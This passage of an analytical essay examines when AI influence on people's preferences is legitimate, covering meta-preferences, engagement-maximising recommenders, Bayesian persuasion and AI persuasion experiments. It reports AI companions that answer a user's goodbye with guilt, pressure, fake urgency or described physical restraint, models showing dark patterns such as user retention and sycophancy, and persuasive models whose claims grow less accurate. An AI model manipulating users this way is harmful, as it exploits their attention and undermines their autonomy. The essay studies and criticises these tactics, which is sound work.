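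Tarsney intends the semi-ideal conditions to be ones in which researchers could place someone, at least approximately, and observe the result. This removes the largest judgements about what people should want, but not all of them. How a farm treats its chickens is relevant to someone's choice of lunch only if the treatment of animals is a reason to choose one food over another. Researchers cannot include everything that anybody considers relevant, because it would be more than a person could read, so they must decide what matters. The order and wording of the material may also affect the result, as they do when a surgeon describes the risks of an operation.

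These decisions are smaller than choosing the right answer for someone. Two people who disagree about whether smoking is worth the risk could probably agree on most of a reading list about it. The conditions are less useful for judging a change of preference, because they don't specify which preferences the person brings to her deliberation. If Elsa reads everything about jazz after a year in the cult, she may well endorse going to another concert. If she had read the same material before joining, she might have preferred to stay at home.

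### Preferences about preferences

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, object to idealised conditions on other grounds. Theories of a person's best interests often refer to what she would want with full information, plenty of time, calm reflection and no pressure. But choosing to trust those conditions is itself a preference about preferences, which they call a meta-preference. Someone might feel that her true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of her life, in which case it is not obvious that calm, informed reflection is the right way to find out what she wants.

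*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that any ethics of preference change should take into account meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It distinguishes several kinds. A person may enjoy a film and wish that she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. She may also have a preference about her future preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A person can wish she didn't enjoy a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it.

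People also have preferences about how their preferences change ("preference-change preferences"). The mushroom-hater might welcome a series of good recipes but object to hypnosis. A test based on these preferences comes closest to a means restriction, except that each person helps decide which means are allowed. Under this test, Daniel's jazz lessons are legitimate because he wanted to understand the music and was happy to learn by listening. Elsa's change is illegitimate unless she wanted the cult to use drugs on her. The test may not settle the case of Finley, who had no view on whether to become a jazz lover and perhaps none on whether an algorithm should make them one.

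Meta-preferences could also help distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues' model treated their situations as identical, and they acknowledge that it can represent preferences about influence only implicitly. They suggest letting each reward function score the move from one reward function to another. Diana, tired on the couch, could then give a low score to being nudged and a high score to becoming someone who likes exercise, while Bob could give low scores to both the conspiracy content and the person it would make him. This works only if Diana really wants to become someone who likes exercise. A trainer that assumes she does is again deciding what is good for her.

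Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who faintly wishes she liked opera has not agreed to have her evenings filled with it.

### Who approves the approver

Ashton and Franklin concede a more serious problem, which is that a recommender system that had to respect a user's meta-preferences could try to change those first, and then change her ordinary preferences with her approval. They don't know how easy this would be. They think meta-preferences are generally more stable, since a fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But they accept that experiences such as chronic illness can alter meta-preferences.

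One could check the meta-preferences against preferences of a still higher order, but a system may have influenced those too, and the same problem arises at every level. The other two standards also have this problem, because the influence may also have changed the desires or judgment they rely on. A cult member may be free to leave every evening but no longer want to, so her ability to change course is worth little. A reader who has learned from her chatbot to distrust doctors may study all the public evidence about a vaccine and reject most of it.

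No one's approval is free of influence, so a test of legitimacy should not require it to be. In a discussion of Ammann's work, a commenter pointed out that leaders have long stirred up jingoism for their own purposes, and suggested that employers instilled much of the value people place on professional success. Ammann agreed that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside such a history. A means restriction probably needs only approval that the system under examination did not produce. Daniel's curiosity came partly from his friend, but it can still be used to judge what an AI tutor then does.

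The simplest way to get such approval is to ask for consent before the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system that understood how an item would change a user's preferences could ask before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains, though not how it will affect them. Consent given before the first contact cannot be a product of the system, but it can be badly informed. Daniel, for example, could not fully grasp what he would come to hear in jazz until he heard it. Elsa's case shows that free consent to the first meeting is not consent to everything that follows.

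Another reply is to keep the change reversible, so that a mistaken approval can be corrected. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes between satisfying a preference that a system has induced and serving a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. On this view, people need meaningful options and the ability to refuse, leave and change their goals. An assistant could faithfully follow someone's stated goal while slowly making them less able to reconsider it.

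Reversibility has to mean that the *person* can undo the change. Bob's conversion wears off as soon as the system stops, but the converted Bob doesn't want to stop it. Some good changes are also irreversible. For example, a student who learns why her favourite argument fails can't go back to finding it convincing.

A third approach is to ask what the person would have wanted without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest treating a shift as safe if it stays within a trusted range, which might be based on how users would have changed without interference. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender system, and report that it works well in simulation. One of these researchers, commenting on Ammann's fourth post, said that the system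 could not drive people into states they would have judged badly without it, but might also fail to bring about good changes that would never have happened otherwise.

The estimate needs a stand-in for a world without the system. Ashton and Franklin criticise that work for using the changes a user would undergo if shown random recommendations. It is hard to see why those changes should count as natural. Letting preferences develop naturally may also leave an addict addicted, and *Constructive Alignment*, which uses meta-preferences as limits on what a system may optimise, concedes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

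Finally, one can require approval at several times. The strictest version is the unanimity rule that left Diana with a silent trainer. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that satisfies it unambiguously desirable, and write the condition as:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>inaction</sub>) for every reachable θ.

Here π is the policy and EU<sub>θ</sub> is its expected total reward as scored by the person in cognitive state θ. A system gains nothing by creating a version of Bob who approves, because the original Bob must approve as well. But the condition gives a veto to every version of a person that any policy could produce. If a discouraging tutor could make a student hate algebra, the version of the student who hates algebra can block lessons from an encouraging tutor. A milder rule might require approval only from the student before the course and again some months after it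 ends. That would allow more teaching, but it would rely on the tutor not having shaped the second answer.

### What a checker needs

A checker applying Ammann's test needs a record of the whole interaction, beginning before the preference changed. The record should show who started the process, whether the person tried to slow or stop it, and how the system responded. If Finley pressed "show me less of this" and the jazz videos kept coming, that is evidence that the change was illegitimate, and a checker who looked only at individual videos would miss it. If Finley never pressed it, the checker can't tell from the record whether they were content or had stopped thinking about it.

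*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives written criteria for judging from a conversation whether an AI system distorted a user's values. The criteria exclude cases in which the user discovers values she already held, revises a moral view after the system corrects a factual mistake, or considers the system's perspective but reaches her own conclusions. This makes the judgement more concrete, but a checker must still distinguish "genuine learning" from "inappropriate adoption", which is much of what a test of legitimacy was meant to settle. The criteria also require that the influence occurred within the interaction, so a slow change over a year of conversations might not be visible in any one conversation.

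Tarsney's test requires judging what people would endorse in conditions they are not in. One could measure this by comparing people's choices before they see a system's output, their choices afterwards, and the choices they endorse after long study of the evidence. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one. He therefore expects that other AI systems will have to do at least part of the assessment, by predicting what people would conclude after such study.

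A checker who relies on meta-preferences needs evidence that the person consented, before the change, to both the kind of change and the method. This evidence is the easiest to keep on file. But the system or its developers can only ask for consent to a change they foresee, and Finley's recommender may not have predicted that it would create an obsession with jazz.

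## Rules against exploiting bias and addiction

A ban on exploiting bias and addiction covers two different problems. A bias distorts how someone weighs reasons, as when a patient reacts differently to a surgeon's survival rate than to the equivalent death rate. Addiction can change what someone does without giving them a reason to do it. For example, autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has thought about whether to watch it, and she may keep watching even though she correctly judges that it's time to go to bed.

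The remedies differ too. A surgeon can correct the framing by giving both figures, but another fact about sleep won't do much for a viewer who already agrees she should stop. A checker looking for exploited bias can start with what the system said. To find compulsive use, the checker must also know how long people stay, how often they come back, and whether they meant to.

### How an engagement reward comes to pay for compulsive use

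Suppose you eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. Your host may conclude that you love chips and refill the bowl, when you were hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of online platforms that make the same mistake. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It can measure how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of greater benefit.

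The user in the model decides using either an impulsive "system 1", which reacts to the item in front of her, or a reflective "system 2", which looks ahead. After each item, there is a probability *p*, called the "moreishness" of the content, that system 1 prompts her to go straight on to the next one. Otherwise, she uses system 2 to decide whether to leave.

While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two phases. In the first, she gains v̄ − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, and she loses W per item, for p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the phases together gives:

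Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, using the example values v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
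| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length will choose the setting in the fourth row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform's data show only steady improvement as it raises moreishness to that setting, but beyond it the user quits "cold turkey".

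The platform could also have made its content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, the average session again lasts ten items, but the user's net benefit is now 10. Average session length therefore can't be used to distinguish the two platforms, although one serves its users well and the other wastes half their time.

A ban on everything moreish would go too far, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better content. If the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, and the other numbers stay the same, the user's net benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest. A rule that pushed p down to zero would leave her slightly worse off than she would be at p = 0.5.

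One optimistic assumption in the model is that the user foresees how long her impulses will keep her on the platform and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. A user who underestimates that time could keep coming back even when her net benefit is negative.

Moreishness is also only one part of addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in economic models of addictive substances, past consumption also changes how much a person will gain from consuming or abstaining later. In their own model, a session does not change the user. A means restriction that covered only changes in beliefs and preferences would therefore not apply to their platform, which is a good reason to write a separate ban on exploiting compulsion.

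### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

The platform cannot work out which choices are impulsive from behavioural data alone, however much it collects. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

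Take a user who can either watch another video or leave, and who always watches. At least three explanations fit:

| Value to her of watching | Value to her of leaving | How she chooses | What she does |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Watches |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Watches |
| 0 | 0 | Watches regardless | Watches |

A helpful system would queue up another video if the first explanation is right, and close the app if the second is. Observing her for another year won't help, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour. The problem remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

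The second explanation looks contrived, but the paper's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't rule it out. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both what a person wants and how she chooses adds very little to the program, so a sensible account of her and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some of the simplest accounts are useless, such as one in which she wants to do exactly what she does and always chooses perfectly, or one in which she wants nothing.

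A realistic account has to be longer because it must state how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic account would have to include that difference as well as the effect itself. They present this part of the argument informally, as a conjecture. The claims about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition.

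Real people surely don't systematically choose the worse option, but that is an assumption about them, which their behaviour alone can't establish. The problem also arises when people reason well. In another of the paper's examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win, and calculate that her cards probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reasoning is sound either way, so we can't tell from the call alone which outcome she wants. Someone who could see how she reached her decision might be able to tell.

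The same problem affects attempts to define exploitation formally. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly. A checker could use this definition to distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but only if the checker already knew her reward function. The definition also has no natural baseline, so a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences too. A system that takes decisions away from her may even score better than one that lets her make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which are much of what a means restriction is supposed to protect.

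### Assumptions and data that help

To get any further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. Kleinberg and colleagues make one when they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. I think that's reasonable for a person who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, but less obviously right for one who stays late at a party.

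Once a designer accepts that assumption, several kinds of data become useful. The simplest comes from asking people how long they want to spend on the platform and comparing their answers with how long they stay. In the fourth row of the session table, the user wants five items on average and consumes ten. This gap can indicate how moreish the content is, but a platform shouldn't try to minimise it, because people who never open the app have no gap.

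Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but the platform can use them to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also make users more satisfied, and to compare satisfaction after long and short sessions. In the model, beyond some session length, longer sessions go with greater benefit if reflective interest tends to outlast impulse (*q* is greater than *p*), and with less benefit if impulse tends to last longer. Using self-reports also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

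A platform can look for signs of moreishness without asking its users. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely explanation. The platform can also suggest breaks, which give users continuing on impulse a chance to leave, while those still enjoying themselves will probably carry on. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, or if more of them switch on break reminders as engagement rises, the platform has evidence that it is keeping them longer than they would like. It could also introduce autoplay and see which content gains the most engagement. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

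Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, sometimes get the missing information without a survey, because users tell them when they intend to leave. When a user types "I'm heading off now", the chatbot's reply can respect or ignore that intention.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how common such goodbyes are. They searched for 60 common farewell expressions and found them in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users were the most likely to say they were leaving.

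The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. The language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers classified each reply.

Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies contained at least one tactic classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which accounted for 34% of the manipulative replies. Others implied that the companion would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the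 goodbye.

These figures depend on what counts as manipulation. "You're leaving already?" can be ordinary friendliness, and a checker who did not count it as manipulation would cut the total by as much as a third. The test also cannot show why the companions behaved this way. The companies may have rewarded the models for keeping users in the conversation, or the models may equally have picked up clinging behaviour from romantic fiction.

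To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
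| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let her go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Announcing "one more thing" to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 |

Statistical analysis suggested that people wrote more after the "one more thing" message out of curiosity, and that anger was one reason they wrote more after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the increases. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants replied politely, some reassuring the chatbot as they left.

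This looks like the conflict in the engagement model, in which people carry on after they've decided to stop, but the experiment is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Participants were told to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to stay. Even the strongest tactic added only about a minute and a half, and one session cannot show addiction. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked about equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

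In a final experiment, 1,137 people read the replies and said how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the physical restraint and 46 after a neutral goodbye. After the "one more thing" message it averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, even though people recognised the message as more manipulative. A company that changed its tactics only in response to complaints or cancellations would therefore drop the crudest ones and keep the most effective one.

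General-purpose chatbots can produce similar messages. *DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", designs that steer users in ways that may not serve them. It collected 9,240 responses from 14 models, used other language models to label them, and found dark patterns in 48% of cases on average. The rate for "user retention" reached 97% in one model, Llama 3 70b, while sycophancy appeared in only 13% of cases across all models. The newest models tested date from 2024, so these rates are not a guide to current ones. *DarkBench* also took only one response to each prompt, so it did not measure whether messages that might keep people talking actually did.

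### What the written rules forbid

Two AI companies have published rules for their own models that bear on such messages. Anthropic uses a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, to help train its chatbot Claude. Fortune (2026) reported on the current version in January 2026 and contrasted it with the 2023 version, a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the *Model Spec* (2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

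The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems generally. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. Both have applied since February 2025.

| Rule | Means it names | Emotional appeals | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Deception, bribery as a way to change beliefs, and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases | Allowed if accurate and relevant | No |
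| OpenAI's public commitment in the 2025 *Model Spec* | Targeted or scaled manipulation, and undermining human autonomy | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Not banned as such | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Not banned as such | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

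Anthropic's document comes closest to restricting the means of influence. It permits evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass someone's rational agency. A photograph of a diseased lung would probably pass, because the fear it causes is relevant to smoking. "I exist solely for you" would fail in an ordinary conversation because it isn't true. Fiction and role-play are different, because the document applies its honesty rules only to sincere statements. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to judge, because it would be considerate if Claude had remembered something useful but a trick if it had nothing to add.

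Anthropic treats engagement separately from manipulation. Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support. This is sensible, but it brings back the identification problem, because Claude has to judge from a conversation what the person would endorse. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to strict rules, but acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify.

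The OpenAI commitment covers what the company will let others do with its models. The words "targeted or scaled" fit a propaganda campaign better than a single message urging a user not to end a chat, although a companion app that sent such messages to millions of people would arguably be manipulating them at scale.

The AI Act is broader than the companies' rules in that it covers systems that distort people's behaviour even if nobody intended them to. This avoids some of the difficulty of attributing intentions to an algorithm, although the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) brings part of it back. The Act is narrower in that the distortion must be material, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. Ninety-eight seconds of unwanted conversation would hardly qualify, but months of such conversations might, since the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time.

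Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans, lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. The guidelines also apply Article 5(1)(b) to addiction, with the example of a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to make children play compulsively. The article does not list an adult's compulsive habit, by itself, as a vulnerability.

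The EU's Digital Services Act deals with addictive design more directly. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The Act also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

Two American states have laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws also require protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties are easy to check,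 but they leave operators a good deal of freedom over how their chatbots respond when a user tries to end a conversation.

### What a transcript can show

A checker can identify several violations from one exchange. If the companion ignores a goodbye, claims that it will suffer, or describes blocking the door, the checker needs only to read the text and know whether the user had asked for a role-play. For the "one more thing" message, the checker can read on to see whether the companion had anything to add.

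Other violations appear only when a checker compares many transcripts. A system might use its strongest appeals only on lonely users, or learn which ones make a particular person stay. De Freitas and colleagues started a new conversation for each test, and on Replika a new account, so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the results. This made the replies comparable, but the test couldn't detect a companion that adapts to one person over several weeks. To detect that, researchers would need simulated users with a history, or real users who agreed to share theirs.

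Compulsive use may leave no trace in the text. An AI companion could say a courteous goodbye every time and still take up six hours of someone's day. The hours alone wouldn't prove a violation, because in the engagement model long sessions can mean that the content is good. The checker also needs to know how long the person intended to stay, whether she has tried to cut down, and what happens when something interrupts her. The operator can record much of this, but an outside auditor can't get it from transcripts.

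California's three-hour reminder could supply some of the missing evidence. It works much like the suggested breaks in the engagement model, so if large numbers of teenagers closed the app within a minute of seeing it, that would suggest many had been ready to leave for some time. An operator could check this by recording when each reminder appeared and when the session ended.

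## How true evidence and sound argument can still mislead

Under rules against exploiting bias and addiction, an AI system may influence people only through evidence and argument. A system that followed these rules would not invent a deadline or pretend to be hurt when a user says goodbye. But it would still choose which evidence to look for and which to mention, and that choice alone can greatly benefit a speaker.

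### The honest prosecutor

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, so he can't lie about the results or hide them.

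His best plan is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get an incriminating result, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then works out how likely guilt is, given that result:

P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to convict. The table compares his plan with two alternatives.

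| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that settles every case | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best plan | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right under the prosecutor's plan, the same number he would get right with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

Suspicion doesn't protect the judge, because she already knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and her calculation allows for it. Bayes' rule, the formula she uses, requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average out to what she believed before. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to her original 30%. Within that limit, the prosecutor can choose how to spread her beliefs. He makes the incriminating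 result just strong enough for her to convict, and he loses nothing when the investigation clears the other 40 defendants, since she would have acquitted them anyway.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can gain in this way whenever the listener wouldn't already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't alter what she does. Many shoppers and voters meet these conditions. The paper applies the model to lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials. An AI assistant that decides which searches to run before answering a question is in much the same position.

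Arguably, nobody misled the judge, because she correctly believes that half the people she convicts are guilty. She only lacks the evidence that a better investigation would have produced. But in the model she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, an advantage most listeners don't have. If she took an incriminating result as proof, she would convict the same 60 people and be certain that all of them were guilty.

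A higher standard of proof helps her. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants (0.3 / 0.9), and about three of the people convicted would be innocent. This again assumes that she knows how he designed the investigation.

### What a check of each statement misses

Someone who checked whether each of the prosecutor's statements was true would find nothing wrong, and the same check would miss several other techniques. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how language models with a goal distort the facts they are given, draws on older research about people, including work on framing, the order of arguments, the precision of numbers, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A car seller palters if he answers a buyer's question about engine trouble by saying that the car started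 first time this morning.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news stories into eight types, including missing background, comparisons and consequences. Someone who lists real crashes to keep a friend off a plane leaves out a comparison with the number of flights that land safely.

A speaker can also mislead by making more claims than the listener can weigh, even if each one is true and relevant. In recent experiments, the number of claims was among the best predictors of how well AI systems persuade.

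### Persuasion by volume

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random.

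AI systems instructed to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for those instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

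The most effective method was also the one a means restriction would permit, which looks encouraging, but the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would change someone's belief, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked the models to be inaccurate.

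Inaccuracy may not have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If inaccuracy did not add to persuasion, a filter that removed every false claim might leave a system about as persuasive as before, provided that the system could find enough true claims to replace them. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

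*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual, and to tailor its arguments to the person. The model moved support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points.

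Lin and colleagues analysed 27 rhetorical strategies and found that the use of factual information was one of the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. Yet which way people moved depended on which candidate the researchers had assigned to the model. The same evidence about Harris and Trump was available in both cases, so the difference must come from which evidence the model selected, how it presented that evidence, and what it got wrong. The experiment can't separate these effects. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, despite being told to be truthful.

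Facts can also correct people. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* finds that conversations with an AI system weaken unfounded beliefs, whether or not people think they are talking to a human expert. It attributes this effect to the facts and evidence the system supplies. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI systems can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs, and suggests that a large volume of apparent facts might persuade people of accurate and inaccurate beliefs about equally well.

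### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could match this. Its four experiments comprised 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three, AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policies. The human persuaders included elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

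| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. (The lead in the last row compares them only with AI in the same experiment.) The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

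The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

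Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasion. It also doesn't show why more claims would persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Which of these is right matters for a means restriction, because finding the one argument a listener cares about is what a good adviser does, while impressing her with the length of a list exploits a mental shortcut.

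In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a fourth experiment, on donations from a £1 bonus, AI raised giving to Save the Children by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, but neither affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These were mostly short conversations with strangers. It remains untested whether an assistant that someone consults every day could sustain the effect.

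### Telling people what the system is for

The most obvious remedy is to disclose the system's goal, which the European Commission's guidelines also expect of lawful persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with a campaign chatbot. Telling participants that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. They mentally argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and found the chatbot colder. They didn't leave the conversation early, so the notice seems to have changed how they listened.

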